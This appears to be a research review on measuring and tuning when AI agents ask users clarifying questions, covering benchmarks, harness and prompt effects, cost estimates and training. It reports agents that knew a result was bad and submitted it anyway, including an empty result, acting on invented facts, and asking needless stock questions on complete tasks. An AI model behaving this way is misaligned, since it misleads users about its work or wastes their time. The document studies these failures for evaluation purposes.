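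The first test overstates what an agent notices unprompted, because telling it to look for gaps is itself a hint. The agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions, tends to understate what it notices, because the agent doesn't have to write down everything it takes into account.

### Noticing the gap

Stoisser and colleagues audited the traces of runs in which agents could not ask for clarification. A language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the ambiguity and, separately, whether the final answer invited the user to correct the agent's choice. These are the results for the forecasting tasks with two possible target columns.

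| Model | Trace names the ambiguity | Trace only hints at it | Trace is silent | Answer invites correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually detected the problem but didn't mention it in its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often seems to have missed it.

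In a second set of tasks, the request didn't say how the predictions would be scored, so the agent couldn't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes/no labels. Four of the five models never mentioned this in their traces, and Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it in 9% of runs. But a model that doesn't mention missing information may still be able to detect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those four, yet when it could ask one question and was told to do so only if necessary, it asked on 70% of the incomplete tasks and none of the complete ones. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.4 never asked. Under a looser one, it asked on all the incomplete tasks and 87% of the complete ones, so it showed little sign of telling them apart under either instruction.

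*AgentHabit* (2026) has a useful scheme for reading traces. The reader finds the first missing fact that could change the result and classifies the agent's first response to it. The agent may ask and wait, ask while carrying on, state an assumption, make one without stating it, or leave out the part of the work that depends on the fact. If the assumption is unstated, the reader also has to check the agent's reasoning, because only that can show whether the agent recognized it was making one.

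Evaluators can also narrow down the fault without reading the agent's reasoning. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested five models on full task descriptions and on damaged ones. A model given a damaged description could get the full one by asking a relevant question. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one in 62 pairs of runs. It asked nothing in 59 of them, so badly worded questions and misused answers can explain at most three of these failures.

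### Recognising ambiguity and still answering

Su and Cardie tested whether models ask for clarification when they recognise that a question is ambiguous. They put each of their 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models in two settings. In one, the model had to answer the question, and GPT-5-nano checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. In the other, the model had to say whether the question was ambiguous and list its possible meanings. They ran both settings with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages.

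The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for all ten models.

| Model | Retrieved text | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Yes | 74.8% | 47.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
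| | Yes | 64.0% | 29.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| | Yes | 63.3% | 38.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Average of ten | No | 61.9% | 49.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| | Yes | 59.1% | 38.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The models called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about only 1.2% of them. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". They suggest that rewarding models in training for answers people find helpful teaches the models not to express uncertainty, but they don't test this explanation.

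The models are also worse at recognizing ambiguous questions than the word "knowing" suggests. Without retrieved text, they called half of the clear questions ambiguous too. Their balanced accuracy averages 56%, where chance is 50%. The low ask rates were measured with the models instructed to answer, so they partly reflect compliance with that instruction. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and an evaluator would need to repeat the comparison on a current agent with an ask tool.

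Giving models retrieved text cut their average ask rate on ambiguous questions by about two-thirds. Their balanced accuracy at recognising ambiguity rose slightly, to 60%, so worse recognition doesn't explain the drop. Su and Cardie think the passages signal to the models that the question can be answered. If so, an agent that searches before it acts may ask less because it has found plenty of material, even when none of it clarifies what the user meant. Running the same incomplete tasks with and without the documents would show whether this is happening.

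A model can also call a question ambiguous for the wrong reason. Even when the models correctly identified a question as ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to a shared name more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. An agent that misidentifies the gap will ask about the wrong thing, so evaluators should check the interpretations it lists as well as whether it calls the question ambiguous.

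### Doubt about the request and doubt about the next action

An agent that notices a gap in a request may be right to ignore it. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, found that people seldom ask about ambiguous wording. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, a way to keep the conversation short. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. Models built for reasoning were more likely to ask.

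To judge whether a question is worth asking, an agent has to know where its doubt comes from. Suppose two shopping agents each report 60% confidence, so each has a 40% chance of failing. The first has a complete description of a shirt but must search hundreds of near-identical products. The search accounts for 38 of the 40 percentage points, and the request for 2. The second was told only "find me a shirt", and the request accounts for 38 points and the search for 2. If failure wastes 60 minutes, a perfect answer from the user saves the first agent 1.2 minutes on average and the second 22.8. A 3-minute question is worth asking only in the second case, even though both agents report the same confidence.

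*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step. The first is the 0-to-1 rating of the request from the shopping and household tests:

- 0 means that the request settles everything.
- 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing.

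The agent gives and explains this rating before it picks an action. It then states how confident it is that the action will help. Both numbers and their explanations stay in its history, so it can use them in later steps.

The reasoning behind this is sound, but the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of having two scores. The new prompt also requires the agent to ask at 0.5 or higher and tells it to be "meticulous" about open choices. The single-score prompts only tell the agent to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give them a rule too, such as asking whenever confidence falls below 60%. The second score doesn't fix over-asking either, since some models asked more often on complete tasks when they used it.

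The extra ratings may also make the agent worse at its task. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 27.8% with one score kept in the history and 27.0% with two. The paper attributes the drop to the longer prompt, citing failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete. A difference of 0.8 points over roughly 2,500 runs per method could easily be due to chance. Still, it is safer to collect these ratings in runs that aren't used to measure performance.

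### What failed runs look like

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs on HiL-Bench. The model sorted them into three groups: misused tools, faulty logic, and "alignment" failures, in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. It then picked a cause within each group.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly acted on wrong beliefs. On the database tasks without the ask tool, 76% to 89% of their logic failures came from a false premise, and 74% to 93% of their tool failures were mostly plausible calls with the wrong parameters. When a request mentioned "stable economic conditions", GPT-5.4 matched the phrase to a column that, according to its documentation, did not exist. The ask tool barely changed this pattern, as one would expect of agents that rarely notice that something is missing. The pattern may not persist in later GPT models, since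 GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the blockers across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 4.6 looked like the opposite case, but the evidence comes from only 20 alignment failures on the database tasks, in runs without the ask tool, when it had nobody to ask. In 9 of those failures (45%), it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. In one run it concluded that the task was impossible and then handed in an empty result. The runs with the tool are a better test of whether it acts on its doubts.

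| Model | Knew and submitted anyway, no ask tool | Knew and submitted anyway, with ask tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 25 (20%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 22 (18%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |

With the tool available, Claude hardly stands out. All four models sometimes had clear evidence of a bad result and neither asked nor stopped.

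Gemini 3.1 Pro varied most between domains. On the database tasks without the ask tool, 56% of its tool failures were stalls, in which it explored without ever making the decisive call, and 38% were wrong calls. With the tool, stalls fell from 28 to 3 and wrong calls from 19 to 14, so if the two conditions covered similar numbers of runs, both problems became less common. Because stalls fell more, they made up only 18% of the remaining failures, and wrong calls made up 82%. Trinh and colleagues take this shift as a sign that access to a person got Gemini to act, mostly incorrectly, which seems too negative given the lower counts. On the coding tasks, the tool brought no such improvement, and unfinished work became more common.

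The classifier gave nearly the same labels when it judged the same runs again (kappa 0.93), but that only shows consistency. People checked random samples while the categories were being developed, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the final labels.

### Stopping too soon and misusing the answer

*Beyond Correctness* tested whether database agents stop asking too soon by making them ask a set number of questions before submitting a query. Performance improved substantially, so the agents had been stopping too early. With two compulsory questions, most of the questions addressed an ambiguity that annotators had marked, but with ten, fewer than half did. An evaluator can raise the required number step by step. If the extra questions still concern real gaps, the agent could find those gaps but did not ask about them without being made to. Once the questions become trivial,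 the agent can't identify any more gaps.

The last stage is harder to isolate. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. For example, Meta's "operating income" could mean $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. GPT-5 answered 20% of the questions correctly when it could question a simulated user, and 95% when it was told the intended meaning at the start. Agents usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity, so the paper concludes that they fail to turn the clarified meaning into an answer.

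That may be only part of the explanation. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the average question had 2.2 bits of ambiguity, equivalent to between four and five equally likely readings. One yes/no reply removes at most 1 bit. An agent could therefore ask about the right thing, hear "no" and answer while several readings remained, which would mean it stopped asking too soon. But forcing GPT-5 to ask four rounds of questions cut its score to 1.5%, so asking more didn't solve the problem by itself. To measure misuse of answers alone, an evaluator would need to count only the runs in which the replies left a single reading.

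### Do questions track uncertainty?

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which it is easy to tell whether a description is good enough. The model sees three grids of nine coloured squares and a person's description of one, such as "Middle square is dark purple", and has to pick the right grid. The colours in the three grids are very different in easy rounds and similar in hard ones.

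The researchers first had each model answer every round five times without asking questions. They measured its confidence by the share of answers that agreed. They then ran the rounds again and told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain. If the model asks because it is uncertain, it should ask more often in rounds where its earlier answers differed or were wrong.

| Model | Correct without asking | Ask rate, easy rounds | Ask rate, hard rounds | Correct without asking, on rounds where it later asked |
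|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 6% | 17% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 26% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 0% | 0% | No questions |

GPT-5-mini asked more often on hard rounds and on rounds it tended to get wrong. The larger Qwen model asked about as often on easy rounds as on hard ones. On the full dataset of more than 11,000 rounds, though, it favoured rounds on which it was less accurate (63% against 71% overall). The smaller Qwen model was wrong almost half the time and never asked, yet its five answers agreed 88% of the time on average. A weakness of this measure of confidence is that a model looks certain if it makes the same mistake every time.

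One of the researchers then answered the larger Qwen model's 116 questions. Only 42% were relevant to the task, and when a question wasn't, the researcher gave a clearer description of the grid instead. The model had the right grid in 90 of these rounds before it got the answers and in 86 afterwards. Ali and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the answers badly or asked for things it didn't need. The second explanation has some support, because the model was already right in more than three-quarters of the rounds.

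### Why agents ask needlessly

An agent may ask because it is uncertain about its own ability. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models seldom report being unable to answer a question. When told to choose a reason for their uncertainty, they tended to choose missing documents or an ambiguous question, even when the real cause was their own limited reasoning. An agent that makes this mistake will ask the user to clarify a request that is clear but difficult.

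Some evidence from agents supports this. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues found that agents asked more often on tasks that agents failed even with the original, complete request. The rates were 31% against 26% when the task was to carry out an action, and 7.5% against 2.9% when it was to gather information. These differences are modest, and harder tasks may also have more details for a user to leave out. A cleaner test uses only tasks with complete requests, sorted by how often the agent solves them. If the agent asks on, for example, 4% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half, it is probably mistaking difficulty for ambiguity.

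Other needless questions look like stock phrases. When Stoisser and colleagues told agents that they could ask one question, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on the complete forecasting tasks were about style. On the complete tasks that stated the scoring method, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's questions asked for things outside the task, such as modelling advice. Such questions could fit almost any request, which suggests that the agent is asking just because it can. An evaluator can remove the names from a batch of questions and have someone match them to their tasks. If the person can't, the questions probably came from habit.

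An agent may also ask only because its instructions mention asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. When an agent has this fault, its ask rates on complete and incomplete tasks move together as the instruction changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every task under the loose instruction, but under the strict one it asked on 5% of both the complete and the incomplete scoring-method tasks.

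That instruction may be in the harness, where the evaluator might not think to look. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that the rate at which agents requested information varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points). Before blaming the model, an evaluator should run it on the same tasks in a second harness and compare the system prompts. If the needless questions disappear, an instruction in the first harness probably caused them.

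## Changing how often an agent asks by prompt and harness

Someone who can't retrain an agent can still change its instructions, what it knows about the user, the tool it uses to ask questions, and the steps the harness takes it through. Each of these can greatly affect how often the agent asks. It is harder to tell whether the agent also gets better at choosing when to ask, because most published tests used only incomplete requests.

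### The wording of the instruction

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench, first with their standard instructions and then with added ones. OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7. The first version of the added instructions let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the codebase. One variant replaced this permission with a no-inference rule, under which even an answer implied by the codebase was not enough. Another kept the rule and also told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail the task.

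| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@3, standard instructions | 7% | 3% |
| Pass@3, mandate and no-inference rule | 53% | 12% |
| Best pass@3 with any wording | 53% | 15% |
| Extra questions per attempt under the mandate | 4.2 (from 0.5 to 4.7) | 0.9 |

HiL-Bench tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, so Codex under the mandate asked slightly more than one question per blocker.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds to being told to ask, while Claude Code responds more to being told not to infer. They report that the no-inference rule improved Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%. This must be a relative improvement, because Claude Code never scored above 15%, so the rule added at most 2.7 percentage points. If the test had 150 tasks, which would fit the other percentages, that is about four tasks, so the evidence about Claude Code is weak. The two agents also used different models,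 so the difference between them may have little to do with the harnesses.

Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, and Trinh and colleagues don't report how often agents ask on complete tasks, so their results can't show that Codex became better at judging when to ask. An agent that started asking about everything could have improved just as much.

Both instructions also suit HiL-Bench unusually well. The warning that an agent will fail if it doesn't ask is roughly true of every task in the benchmark, but it would be false for any task with a complete request. The no-inference rule does little harm there because HiL-Bench requires that the files never contain the answer. In the 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, however, the agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later, and the rule would have made it ask for them.

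Whether the mandate saves users time could depend on the missing figure, the number of questions it adds on complete requests. A rough calculation assumes that one request in ten is incomplete, a question takes 3 minutes, solving one more task saves 60 minutes, and Codex's 46-point gain applies to each incomplete request. In 100 requests, the mandate solves 4.6 more tasks, which saves 276 minutes, and adds 42 questions on the 10 incomplete requests, which take 126 minutes. That leaves a saving of 150 minutes. Adding 50 questions across the 90 complete requests, or about 0.6 each, would cancel that saving. If Codex asked 4.2 extra questions on each complete request, users would lose about 16 hours overall.

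HiL-Bench's existing full-information versions could fill this gap by serving as controls, if the agent kept its ask tool and the same instructions.

Trinh and colleagues also found that guidance on when to ask, guidance on how to phrase questions, and repeated reminders each helped, but the wording that worked best in one harness could worsen results in another. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt also varied between models. Their strongest prompt reduced both of Claude Sonnet 4's error rates but made DeepSeek almost stop asking.

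### What the agent knows about the user's time

In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions without a note about the user. It asked 266 when a note described the user as a waiting supervisor, and 124 when the note described a busy executive.

The waiting supervisor's 80 extra questions raised the average checkpoint score by 2.3 points out of 100. Over 300 runs, that partial progress is equivalent to 6.9 whole tasks. At 3 minutes each, the questions take 240 minutes, or about 35 minutes per task's worth of progress. A supervisor who is already watching may need only a minute per question, or about 12 minutes per task's worth of progress.

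The busy executive's note reduced the number of questions by 62 and lowered the score by 6.6 points, or 19.8 tasks' worth of progress. If each interruption takes 15 minutes, including recovery time, the note saves 47 minutes for each task's worth of progress lost. That makes it a good instruction for small jobs but a bad one for work that would take hours to redo. If each question takes only 3 minutes, the note saves 9 minutes per task's worth of progress lost, which is rarely enough to justify using it.

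These notes describe the user and also give the agent instructions. The supervisor's note ends with "Do not guess", while the executive's tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the user's availability from the effect of the instructions. An evaluator could separate them by changing the description and keeping the instruction the same.

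Pu and colleagues say the agent has a strong intuition for which questions are optional. With the busy executive, it asked 0.22 questions per run on benign variants, where it could manage without the missing detail. With the waiting supervisor, it asked 0.99 per run on the outcome-critical variants. If that average comes from the same 300 runs, it must have asked nearly as much, about 0.78 per run, on the other variants, where the detail mattered only sometimes or not at all. None of the requests was complete, and the standard prompt already warned that critical information might be missing, so the effect of these notes on complete requests is unknown.

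### The ask tool

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity have built-in tools for asking the user questions, but rarely used them in the *HiL-Dynamics* tests. Trinh and colleagues attribute this partly to harnesses that strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to implementation. If an agent discovers a gap while editing the code and the harness no longer lets it ask, rewording the prompt won't help. To reduce under-asking, it therefore makes sense to check when the harness allows questions before rewriting the prompt.

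The researchers then gave these agents an additional ask tool, hoping that the agents' training and built-in instructions wouldn't restrict its use. The agents used it much more effectively than the built-in one. But the new tool came with new instructions about asking, so either could have caused the change. Testing each tool with each set of instructions would separate their effects.

The rest of the harness also affects how often an agent asks. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in both Claude Code and OpenHands on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks. The agent could ask up to five questions per task.

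| | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Known gaps the agent asked about | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Questions that hit a new gap | 20.9% | 14.3% |
| Over-asking rate on complete tasks | 5.0% | 32.5% |

With OpenHands, the model asked about a third more of the gaps, but the number of complete tasks it interrupted also rose from 4 to 26 out of 80. Even with so few complete tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the over-asking rates (about 1% to 12% and 22% to 44%) don't overlap.

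### Five models in four harnesses

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, is the largest comparison of harnesses. Huang and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses. In each harness, every model attempted seven versions of each of the 48 tasks (one complete and six incomplete) three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

On incomplete requests, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. NullClaw is also why ask rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points between harnesses, down from 7.4, and 2.7 between models.

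NullClaw didn't have the same effect on every model, either. These are the ask rates on incomplete requests:

| Model | NullClaw | Codex | NanoBot | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.3% | 8.9% | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5% | 13.1% | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.1% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

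Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw made DeepSeek V4 Pro ask about 16 times as often and GPT-5.6 Sol about half as often. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness caused these changes. NullClaw restricted agents to their workspace and certain commands, for example, while Codex ran in a non-interactive mode that bypassed approvals.

According to the appendices, agents given complete requests asked 6.3 percentage points more often in NullClaw than in the other harnesses on average, so NullClaw's over-asking rate is at least 6.3%. On incomplete requests, the difference was 17.0 points. If 100 of 1,000 requests are incomplete, switching to NullClaw would make the agent ask in about 17 more of those and 57 more of the complete ones, so more than three-quarters of the additional interruptions would be needless.

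### Estimating what answers would have gained

Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so Huang and colleagues estimated what the answers would have been worth. When an agent asked something, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of three runs by the same model and harness on the complete request. Runs without a question kept their result. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *F* be the success rate with the complete request. Then

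estimated gain = average of *C*(*F* − *J*).

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Replacing the results raised success in those runs by about 75.5 points, so the overall gain is 0.318 × 75.5 ≈ 24 points, from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, an answer would have raised success by almost as much (64.8 points) in the runs where agents asked, but they asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the overall gain is 3.2 points.

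The method assumes that any question, however narrow, gets all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as well as if it had had that information from the start. It also doesn't account for the downsides of asking or for any forbidden action the agent took before its question.

Pu and colleagues' MCP-Atlas results allow a rough check of these assumptions, because a simulated user did answer the agent's questions. Each estimate below is the share of runs in which the agent asked a question, multiplied by the difference in checkpoint score between complete and incomplete requests.

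| Model | Runs with a question | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 27 points | 23 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 24 points | 23 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 22 points | 21 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 18 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 42 points | 23 points |

The estimate comes close for four models but is almost twice the actual gain for GPT-5.2, which asked nearly every time and often asked badly. (The close matches are partly luck. The four models probably asked more often when the detail mattered, which a run-by-run estimate would count in their favour.)

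This matters for NullClaw because its estimated gain also comes from frequent questions. The estimate raises NullClaw's success rate on incomplete requests from 19.9% to 36.0% and Codex's from 22.2% to 29.6%, which puts NullClaw ahead. If NullClaw's agents achieved only half of their estimated gain, as GPT-5.2 roughly did, they would reach 28%, and Codex might still be ahead.

### A planning stage before the work

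A harness can have the agent write a plan before it starts, which might reveal gaps in the request when answers are most useful. Pu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on the incomplete office tasks from TheAgentCompany, comparing their standard agent with one that made an explicit plan and then carried it out step by step.

| | Standard agent | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate, outcome-critical variants | 74% | 77% |
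| Ask rate, divergent variants | 73% | 79% |
| Ask rate, benign variants | 58% | 88% |
| Questions per asking run | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Pass@3 with the ask tool | 40.3% | 37.3% |

Planning hardly changed the ask rate when the missing detail was essential, but raised it by 30 percentage points when the agent could do without the detail. The average number of questions per run, counting runs with none, rose from 1.3 to 2.0, but the agent solved no more tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning reveals more uncertainty. If so, the agent should have resolved much of that uncertainty itself.

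The planning agent also did better on the outcome-critical variants, scoring 18.4% against 17.5%, a difference of less than one task out of 40. The result on the benign variants is more striking, but it covers only 15 variants and one model from 2025. A planning stage may still suit a harness that allows questions only at the start, as long as someone checks how often it leads the agent to ask questions about complete requests.

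### A second agent that looks for gaps

*Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a separate "intent agent" to follow the work so far and look for missing information, while the main agent explores and edits the code. On incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 69.4% of issues with this arrangement in OpenHands, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The later version of the paper extends the result to open-weight models.

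An article about using Codex, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from that version.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by a single agent | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Resolved with the intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Resolved with the complete report | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Ask rate with the intent agent | 68.8% | 87% |
| Questions per task with questions | 3.06 | 8.71 |

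Claude resolved 54.8% of issues when it couldn't ask questions. The percentages are consistent with 500 tasks, which would mean that about 1,050 questions helped it resolve 73 more issues, or about 14 questions per additional issue. If each question takes the user 3 minutes, that is about 43 minutes per additional issue resolved. Kimi reached the same final score but asked far more questions.

Part of the improvement may come from better timing. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when answers tend to be less useful. With the intent agent, 85% of questions came in the early and middle stages.

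The article also says that Claude correctly recognised when it didn't need to ask, and the results give this some support. On the 156 tasks where Claude asked nothing, it resolved 77%, almost exactly the share of the same tasks it resolved when it couldn't ask. On the tasks where it did ask, its success rate rose from about 44% to 66%. But the 156 may just have been the easy ones. All the reports were also incomplete, so the results don't show how often the intent agent would interrupt a user whose report was complete.

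Fang and colleagues later tested the same idea on their mixed set of 419 incomplete and 80 complete tasks. Averaged over four models, adding an intent agent to a plain prompt raised the share of gaps the agent asked about from 19.3% to 23.6%, but lowered the share of questions that asked about a new gap from 41.6% to 33.0%. Judging from the figures for GPT-5.5, the intent agent more than doubled the number of questions, and only about 15% of the additional ones asked about a gap.

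These tasks were short programming problems, which give an intent agent much less to follow than a long session in a codebase, so the result doesn't refute Edwards and Schuster. It does suggest that a second agent finds more gaps partly by asking more questions on all tasks, complete or not. Questions on complete tasks and badly aimed questions on incomplete ones both lower the share of useful questions, so that measure doesn't show how many of each the agent asked.

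### Checking each question before the user sees it

CONTRA, the method Fang and colleagues propose, generates many questions and then discards most of them:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behavior and questions the request already answers. To drop one as answered, it has to cite the words that settle it.
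3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. The harness runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different outputs on at least one input.
5. It asks one question at a time, and after each reply decides whether any of the others is still worth asking.

The fourth step is a practical version of the value of information, because it drops questions whose answers wouldn't change the program's behavior.

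CONTRA's questions covered 38.0% of the gaps, and 45.4% of the questions were about a new gap. It did better than the plain prompt and the intent agent on both measures. In the comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, its questions covered 20.7% of the gaps, three times as many as Claude Code's, and both had a 5% over-asking rate. With GPT-5-mini, removing the check for questions the request already answers lowered the share of useful questions from 36.2% to 26.5%. Removing only the program comparison lowered it to 28.0%.

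The better questions barely improved the code, though. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3% of the final programs for incomplete tasks passed the tests, compared with 56.1% under plain prompting. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. The method also needs six trial programs for every question it checks, and it works only when the harness can run the alternatives with little compute, so it would be hard to apply to a report or an email.

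Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that waits for the agent to finish, then lists the choices the agent made. In their example, a developer asks for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library. The agent reports success. The plugin then shows that the feature needs another package in a newer version than the library requires, so some users would not get the feature.

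On 40 tasks, the plugin found 262 such decisions, and 116 of them came only from a second model that reviewed the code without reading the agent's report. A user would read about 6.5 decisions per task, though half of the tasks had complete requests. Reading them may take less time than answering questions, but a wrong choice then has to be undone.

### Testing a prompt change

The procedure below tests a new prompt on complete and incomplete requests together. It works equally well for a new ask tool, planning stage or second agent.

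1. **Set the values first.** Write down the share of incomplete requests *p*, the question cost *c*, the error cost *L* and the highest over-asking rate users will tolerate. Choosing them after seeing the results makes it easy to favour the new prompt.
2. **Collect the tasks.** Use complete and incomplete versions of the same requests, then add more complete ones. Include some requests whose missing details are in the files, to catch a prompt that stops the agent from looking. Vague requests from real users are worth reading, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues left them out of their measurements because no verified complete versions existed for comparison.
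3. **Hold some tasks back.** Adjust the wording on about two-thirds of the tasks and run the final comparison on the rest. Otherwise the prompt may fit the peculiarities of the test, as the no-inference rule fits HiL-Bench. Keep both versions of a request in the same group.
4. **Change one thing.** Run the old and new prompts on every held-back task and keep everything else the same, including the ask tool.
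5. **Count the questions blind.** Hide the prompt as well as the version of the task from whoever does the counting, and record the number of questions in each run.
6. **Compare task by task.** Count the complete tasks on which the agent asked under only one of the prompts. If the new prompt stops questions on 6% of complete tasks and starts them on 1%, about 220 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting the change, roughly half as many as each prompt would need with separate groups of tasks.
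7. **Read the new questions.** On complete tasks, some may reveal a real gap that the evaluator missed. On incomplete ones, some may have nothing to do with the gap.
8. **Calculate the cost.** Use the actual number of questions, and try several values of *p* and *L*.
9. **Repeat for every model and harness in use.** The *AM-Bench* results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol show that the same change can have opposite effects.

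Suppose the final comparison uses 100 incomplete and 300 complete requests.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on incomplete requests | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Asked on complete requests | 15 of 300 | 36 of 300 |
| Under-asking rate | 40% | 15% |
| Over-asking rate | 5% | 12% |
| Questions per asking run | 1 | 2 |

Assume that one request in ten is incomplete, a question takes 3 minutes and every missed question leads to a wrong guess. The expected costs in minutes per request are

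- Old prompt: 0.1 × 0.40*L* + 3 × 1 × (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.040*L* + 0.315
- New prompt: 0.1 × 0.15*L* + 3 × 2 × (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.12) = 0.015*L* + 1.158

The new prompt is better only if a wrong guess wastes more than about 34 minutes. If the agent asked just one question in each run where it asked anything, under both prompts, the threshold would be 11 minutes. A company whose users lose 20 minutes to a typical wrong guess would do better to keep the old prompt, or to look for wording that stops the agent from asking the second question.

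## Training an agent to ask when it should

Training can change a model's judgment about when to ask, while prompts and harnesses rely on the judgment it already has. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. To teach a model when to ask, the reward has to favour necessary questions over unnecessary ones.

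### Why success alone is a poor teacher

Suppose every training task is fully specified and the only reward is 1 for success. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time whether or not it asks a question, asking doesn't raise its expected reward, and lowers it if the question uses up a turn the agent needed. Training therefore leaves the ask rate unchanged or reduces it.

If the reward depends only on success, adding incomplete tasks to training can teach an agent to ask, but not when to refrain. If success earns a reward of 1, and the agent succeeds on incomplete tasks 40% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time with an answer, asking raises its expected reward by 0.5. Asking on complete tasks doesn't lower the reward, so an agent that always asks still gets the highest possible reward.

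Reinforcement learning may not teach the agent to ask. A common method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If a model asks 1% of the time and each group has eight attempts, 92% of the groups contain no question to learn from.

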